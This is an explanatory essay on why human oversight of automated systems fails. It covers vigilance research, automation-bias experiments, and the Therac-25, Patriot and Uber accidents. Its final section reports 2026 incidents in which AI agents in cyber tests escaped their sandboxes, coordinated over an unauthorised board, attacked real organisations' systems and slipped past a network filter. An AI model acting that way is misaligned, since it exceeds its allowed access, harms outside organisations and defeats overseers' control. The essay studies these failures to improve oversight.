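Suppose a wrong command closes the coolant valve, and fuel damage begins 90 seconds later. An operator takes 20 seconds to notice the fault, 40 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to reopen the valve, over a link that adds 2 seconds. The total is 77 seconds, so the operator prevents the damage with 13 seconds to spare. If the fault is unfamiliar and takes 60 seconds to understand, the total is 97 seconds, and the valve reopens 7 seconds after the damage begins.

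If one operator in ten needs more than 90 seconds to respond, about one such fault in ten ends in damage, even if the average response is much faster. Distance also adds to the total time. When a drone is controlled through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, its signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the operator's command takes as long to go back.

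With a human in the loop, a wrong command does no harm while it waits for approval, so the supervisor has as long to decide as the equipment can safely go without the right command. For a routine valve adjustment, that may be many minutes. A missile that travels at 1,000 metres per second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If twelve arrive together and each shot needs its own approval, the operator has less than two seconds per missile.

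Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the equipment can shut itself down, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead.

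She also explained why a supervisor takes so long to understand what is happening. People who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up of recent decisions and predictions. This picture takes time to form, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A supervisor who has only been watching has a much less complete picture to act on.

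### How long attention lasts

To prevent harm, the supervisor first has to notice the problem. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study this decline.

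In Mackworth's Clock Test, which he reported in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements. Some volunteers watched for one hour, others for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

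Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The volunteers who took the break recovered completely. Another group received a telephone message after an hour asking them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. A further group watched a second display, which showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and were warned to expect more signals there. This made no difference, so knowing that a moment is dangerous may not be enough to keep someone alert.

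Many later experiments found the same decline. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows results from three laboratories in which observers detected about 67 to 85 per cent of signals at the start and about 50 to 75 per cent after 80 to 120 minutes.

Bainbridge concluded from such work that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible. The results don't support a claim that strong, since observers still detected at least half of the signals after an hour or more. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored up to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. But a supervisor who misses even a quarter of the warning signs is an unreliable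 last defence for a reactor.

Bainbridge's answer was an automatic alarm to detect abnormalities, but it is unclear who would notice if the alarm itself failed. Some plants make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Skills that fade while the machine works

An operator who notices the fault in time may still handle it badly. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overcorrect and make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may now perform like an inexperienced one. That operator also takes over at a bad time, because takeovers usually happen when something has already gone wrong.

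Knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. Someone who has only learned about the process in a classroom may not understand much of it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. This problem may not appear until years after a plant introduces automation. Her paper draws on earlier studies and industry experience, and contains no experiment of its own.

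Some operators resist losing their manual skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She thought they valued these skills partly because having them assured them that they could take over if necessary.

Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, so the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge made this argument about computers that followed explicit rules. With a neural network, even an expert with unlimited time has no list of rules to check the decision against.

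### Errors that come from having an aid

Automation bias leads to either omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, or commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. Such errors have led to outcomes ranging from false legal accusations to deaths, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

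Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people working with and without an automated aid. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with the aid and half with only the flight instruments. The aid monitored the state of the aircraft and recommended decisions. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who worked without it performed better.

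*Automation*, a NASA report on this line of research, explains that the comparison used the same events with and without the aid, so the omission errors could be attributed to the aid's presence rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. The report also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose operators respond correctly to 90 per cent of events without an aid, to 95 per cent when the aid works and to 50 per cent when it fails. If the aid fails on a share *f* of events, operators respond correctly to 95 − 45*f* per cent of all events, which is better than having no aid as long as *f* is below one in nine. This calculation treats all events as equally serious, but a learning system is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, where a mistake can matter most.

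The participants were students rather than pilots, and they used a 1990s aid rather than a neural network. But a later review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that better programs won't remove the problem. It found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut a program's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 to 40 per cent as trust grows. The program would make a tenth as many errors, but uncaught errors would fall by only 40 per cent, from 10 to 6 per 10,000 recommendations.

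### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

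People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

The results only partly support that reading, because a change from a right answer to a wrong one counts the same as a change from wrong to right. Few respondents were near the top of the scale, as only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. The average participant also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50 per cent, and someone who is nearly guessing loses little accuracy by taking advice that is right half the time.

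Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check it, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

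The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians' rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

These results are encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain them, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores and AI background, but neither significantly predicted errors, so the cause of the difference remains open.

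There are two reasons to expect worse results in real use. Half of the AI's advice in the experiment was wrong. A military would presumably use only a program that is right far more often, and people are less careful when automation is reliable. The experiment also tested only for commission errors, and gave cadets no chance to miss an aircraft that the AI had failed to point out.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser. This appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, because the count covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every such round. The figure is therefore a poor measure of distrust.

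### One reviewer and 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 1 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the ten errors misses one a day, or 365 a year. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent misses six a day, or 2,190 a year. If each error could kill someone, even the first reviewer misses far too many.

A reviewer who checks 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day without a break has about 29 seconds for each. That is about three times as long as participants had for their first look at an aircraft in Horowitz and Kahn's easier rounds. It may be enough time to compare a picture with three known features, but not to find out who else is in a building. If a proper check takes two minutes, 1,000 checks take over 33 hours, so the organisation needs five reviewers to finish them in an eight-hour day.

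Even a careful reviewer rejects some correct recommendations. Suppose the reviewer who catches nine of the ten errors also rejects 5 per cent of the 990 correct recommendations. That adds about 50 wrong rejections to the nine right ones, so roughly five out of every six rejections are mistakes. A manager who judges the reviewer by the rejections alone will conclude that the program is usually right and the reviewer is getting in the way. The reviewer then has a reason to approve more recommendations, and catches fewer errors as a result.

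Militaries adopt such programs partly to handle more decisions with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets with only 20 people, and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Much of the work that disappeared probably did not involve checking targets. But if the remaining staff approve as many targets as before, each has far less time to question any one of them.

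### False assurance

A weak check can do more harm than no check if it leads an organisation to use a program it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a plant accepts at most one dangerous valve movement per 10,000 commands. Its managers believe that the reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, so they approve a program that gives a dangerous command once in 1,000. If the reviewer actually catches 40 per cent, six commands in 10,000 will cause a dangerous movement.

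Ben Green made a similar argument about public agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He wrote that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He argued that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean language about human involvement that makes a system look better than it is.

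Some rights under the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to add a person to the process to avoid them. Under European guidance, a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions does not count, but in practice it may be hard for an outsider to show that a reviewer was not really reviewing.

Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred studies and found that, on average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance on decisions but raised it on creative tasks. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse.

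This evidence counts against the claim that a human check always improves decisions, but it doesn't show that supervisors are useless. A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone but still better than the person alone. With an experimental program, nobody yet knows whether the program or the person performs better in the conditions that matter. Average performance is also the wrong measure for a supervisor whose job is to prevent disasters. An operator who overrides 20 harmless valve movements and stops one that would have damaged the core has prevented an accident, even though the overrides lowered average performance.

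Green's objection is therefore strongest against organisations that have never measured which errors their reviewers catch. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. A plant can begin to answer these questions by testing its operators on a simulator while the program gives wrong advice.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

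**Fewer and harder decisions.** Suppose a separate check flags the 100 most doubtful of the 1,000 recommendations, and these contain nine of the ten errors. The reviewer now has almost five minutes for each. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors in this group, about two errors a day get through (one outside the 100 and 0.9 within it), compared with six for a hurried reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors among all 1,000. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives indirect support, since observers detect signals faster and more accurately when there are fewer background events to inspect and when signals are more common.

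The sorting can miss errors in the other 900 recommendations, because a learning system that meets unfamiliar conditions can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Sorting by the harm an error could do is safer than sorting by the program's confidence. If an error in any of the 1,000 could kill someone, a strict human-in-the-loop rule allows no sorting, and the organisation has to slow the program down or hire more reviewers.

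A supervisor needs information independent of the program, because a reviewer who sees only the program's output has nothing to check it against. Bainbridge favoured a proposal for plants to wire the displays for the most important readings directly to the instruments and use computer displays for the detail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify the output independently. Some explanations of the program's reasoning can instead increase misplaced trust.

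Having the information is not enough, because the students in the flight simulator had their instruments too. One way to make people use it is to have them record their own judgment before they see the program's. Both aircraft experiments did this, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much it helps. Making a separate judgment also takes time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

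An organisation can plant known errors in a system's advice and count how many the reviewer catches, provided that none can reach the equipment. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. Ten planted errors a day would give 200 in 20 working days. A reviewer who caught 80 of them would have a catch rate of about 40 per cent, give or take 7 points, which is precise enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 90 per cent.

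Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert by raising the share of errors from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which the share of targets ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. Observers detected more of the targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. That trade is reasonable where a rejection is safe, as with many valve movements, but dangerous where a false alarm means failing to shoot down a missile.

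Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted, and revealing each one straight after they decide, should reduce that risk. Revealing the errors also gives reviewers feedback on their performance, which Mackworth found could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance. But none of the experiments described here planted errors in an AI system's advice over a long period, and an organisation can only plant the kinds of error it has thought of.

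**Training.** The cadets' results suggest that some kind of preparation helps, but not that the benefit comes from lessons about AI. The case for practising the task itself is clearer. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

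*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. A trainer could therefore start new reviewers on batches that contain many errors.

**Rest** has the most direct experimental support of these remedies, at least for people who watch a display. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored performance completely. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 study by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A reviewer who makes a decision every two minutes is busier than someone watching a clock hand, so the best interval may be different. Breaks also require more staff. If the reviewers of the 1,000 recommendations spent alternate half-hours away from the screen,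 the organisation would need nine of them instead of five.

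## What went wrong when people were supposed to be supervising?

Experiments on vigilance and automation bias measure how often supervisors miss something. Accident investigations also examine what the organisation did in the months before, which often determined how much the supervisor could do. In each of the four cases below, a machine did harm that people were supposed to prevent. The Therac-25 radiation machine and the Patriot missile system ran ordinary software, while Uber's test car combined machine learning with hand-written rules. Only the AI agents that got out of their tests in 2026 were learning systems throughout.

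### The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The machine made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a metal target. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment, but the target and a filter absorbed most of its energy. A turntable had to move the target and filter into place before the beam came on. Without them, the strong beam hit the patient directly. Software set the beam, moved the turntable and checked that the two matched.

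The operator sat outside the treatment room, typed in the prescription, started the beam and monitored the patient by camera and intercom. When the software detected a problem, it stopped the treatment and displayed the word "Malfunction" with a number that the manual did not explain. If the software treated the fault as minor, the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. Such faults were routine, and one therapist reported about 40 of them on some days.

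The Therac-25 overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which two computer scientists wrote from public documents.

At a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, the machine stopped after a few seconds and displayed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical treatment is about 200. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital in Yakima, Washington,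 received the modification in September 1985. In December its machine overdosed a woman, leaving stripes of reddened skin on her hip. Leveson and Turner recount that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after the later accidents.

The cause began to emerge after an accident in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction completed within that time. The screen showed the right prescription, but the machine had combined the strong X-ray beam with the turntable position for electrons. It fired, stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. Neither the camera nor the intercom was working that day, and the operator pressed the key to continue. The beam hit the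 patient again as he was trying to get off the table, and he died five months later.

AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction, and the second patient died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist then worked with her and found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a check of the turntable. The Yakima patient died in April, and at least three of the six people died from their overdoses.

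The operators could have stopped pressing the key, but the display gave them no reason to. It indicated an underdose when the patient had received far too much radiation. The operators had the time, authority and working switch that effective supervision requires, but not the information.

The software of an earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar fault. Students training on one in Chicago kept blowing its fuses by entering data in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, devices that physically block the beam unless the settings are safe, and these worked independently of the software. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead, so the same kind of mistake killed a patient on that machine.

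According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 also left out the software, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on it. When the accidents began, investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and looked only there. AECL eventually added an independent turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

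Leveson and Turner describe the Therac-25 case as unusual because coding errors contributed to it. Most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as those that omit conditions nobody thought to include. Hardware interlocks are therefore more important for a learning system, which has no complete list of requirements. But engineers have not always kept them. Leveson observed 30 years later, in *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

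### The Patriot missile batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by programmed rules and launches missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crew were meant to confirm that a target was hostile before they fired.

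At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

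The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a long chain of contributory factors:

- Engineers had set the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles to cover the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. A Tornado coming in to land met them.
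- The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew's check before take-off had found nothing wrong.
- The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and so had a poor picture of the airspace.
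- Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not identifying false alarms.
- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The board judged that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. It also thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado even without that reply. Waiting to fire might have been enough on its own, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

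The crew were in the loop and had a minute to think, but their two sources of information agreed, and a third that might have contradicted them was missing. A crew with two minutes and the same sources might well have fired too, though the extra minute would also have given the Tornado time to turn.

In April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Involving more people didn't help in that case, and is unlikely to help much when they all depend on similar radars and software. People also made such mistakes without relying on the Patriot system. In one case, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

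The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence over the whole campaign. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But they did so while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

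That ratio affects what share of alerts are false. Suppose the computer recognises all nine missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000. It then gives nine correct alerts and about four false ones, so nearly a third are false. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made fewer than one alert in 200 false. A crew who trust every alert would therefore do well in the heavy missile attack the system's designers had in mind, but badly over Kuwait in 2003.

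The Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also found that IFF had performed very poorly, a problem already known from training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. The air defence systems shared so little data that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In the Tornado's case, more operator control would have achieved little without these other fixes, because the crew already controlled the launch.

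American and British officials drew different conclusions about responsibility. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and neither charged nor disciplined anyone. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In both accounts the crew followed their rules of engagement, but the British board counted those rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry called for a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

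### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its own experimental driving program in a Volvo on a test route in Tempe, Arizona. The program did all the driving, including steering, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. One employee sat in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over if a collision threatened.

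A car controlled by an automated driving system still in development hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

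| Seconds before impact | What the program detected and predicted | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | No change apart from a gentle slowdown, which the program planned for a coming turn |
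| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The program plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The program recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second |
| 1 | No change | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the program begins a gradual slowdown |
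| 0.02 | No change | The operator turns the wheel |

The program detected the woman early enough to stop but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell from her movement that she was crossing. It also could account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk only if it consistently tracked them as pedestrians, and it never classified her as one. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this.

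The unstable classification is the kind of error to expect from a learning system in unfamiliar conditions, in this case a person at night with a bicycle held sideways. But the rule that discarded her track and the lack of any provision for jaywalkers look like ordinary design decisions. An engineer could have found both by reading the design, without understanding the trained part.

Uber had also limited the car's automatic braking. When a situation called for hard braking, the program waited one second in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over, and it did not alert her during that second. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If, after the delay, the program could no longer prevent a crash within its braking limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to soften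 the impact.

A rough calculation shows how much this design affected the crash. The program could brake at up to 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. When the program first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 metres away, so a correct prediction then could still have saved her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 metres away, and immediate braking within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. The delay therefore mattered less than the failed prediction, at least with brakes that built up so slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, braking at 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

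The Volvo had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own program was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritise conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system active. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo sells the system, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority, and kept both systems on when it resumed tests nine months later.

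### The operator and her employer

The operator had a clear line of sight to the woman for at least the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. In the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

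The operator of Uber's self-driving test car had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or 34 per cent of the time. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She had driven this route 73 times with the program in control, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with a machine that usually works.

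Uber had made her job harder a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. This let Uber run more cars with the same staff, but it also removed a colleague who might have told her to put the phone down.

The company had a camera pointing at her throughout. It banned phones, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. But managers usually looked at the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone ever reviewed hers. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award in the last quarter of 2017. If a manager had watched a few minutes of video from a trip like her last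 one, the problem would have been obvious.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the safety of road tests. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because of the methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's lax oversight. The state did not ask companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside.

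The ranking of these causes is open to dispute. The operator's distraction was the last failure before the crash, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But Uber already knew from its operators' phone violations that some of them would be distracted, and it had removed the emergency braking and the second person that could have compensated. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its finding of probable cause did not settle who should be held responsible for the crash.

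Prosecutors pursued only the operator. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people, and Uber monitored their attention in real time. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

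### AI agents that left their tests, 2026

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other software. Developers test how well agents can break into computers, partly to learn how dangerous they are. The agents in these cases did not control weapons or reactors. The people in charge were supposed to confine them to practice targets, and to notice and stop them if they reached anything else.

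From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

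METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Reading all the messages and files at ten seconds each would take a person about 194 hours, so no human supervisor could have followed them as they were sent. An automatic alert for any contact between the agents, or with an outside network, would not have required anyone to read them.

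Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, the Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. Some of the breaches dated back to April. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The April breaches became public only at the end of July, which suggests that nobody was watching the boundary of those tests closely, although Anthropic may have known about the breaches for some time before it announced them.

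Both companies paused some of their work. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. But on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools.

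Misconfiguration explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why they attacked unassigned targets. The UK's AI Security Institute examined this behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The public version of Astra has safeguards that the test left out, so the figure doesn't predict how that version behaves. Still, a developer can't count on a more capable agent to stay within its task when a barrier is missing.

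The evidence here is weaker than for the earlier cases because no public body with the NTSB's powers has published an investigation, and the companies supplied much of the account. Still, the supervisors clearly acted too late. In Tempe the operator looked up one second before the impact, and OpenAI identified its agents a week after they had finished.

### The missing precautions

When the harm occurred, engineers already knew how to provide every precaution in the table below. In Uber's case the equipment was already on the car, and in the Therac-25's case it was on an earlier model.

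| Case | Kind of program | Ordinary precaution that was absent | Change made or recommended afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985 to 1987 | Ordinary software | Hardware interlocks independent of the software, and error messages that operators could understand | Hardware circuit to cut off the beam, and a separate turntable sensor |
| Patriot, 2003 | Ordinary software | A working IFF link, full communications with headquarters, and training on false alarms | IFF check after take-off, shared data between systems, and more operator control |
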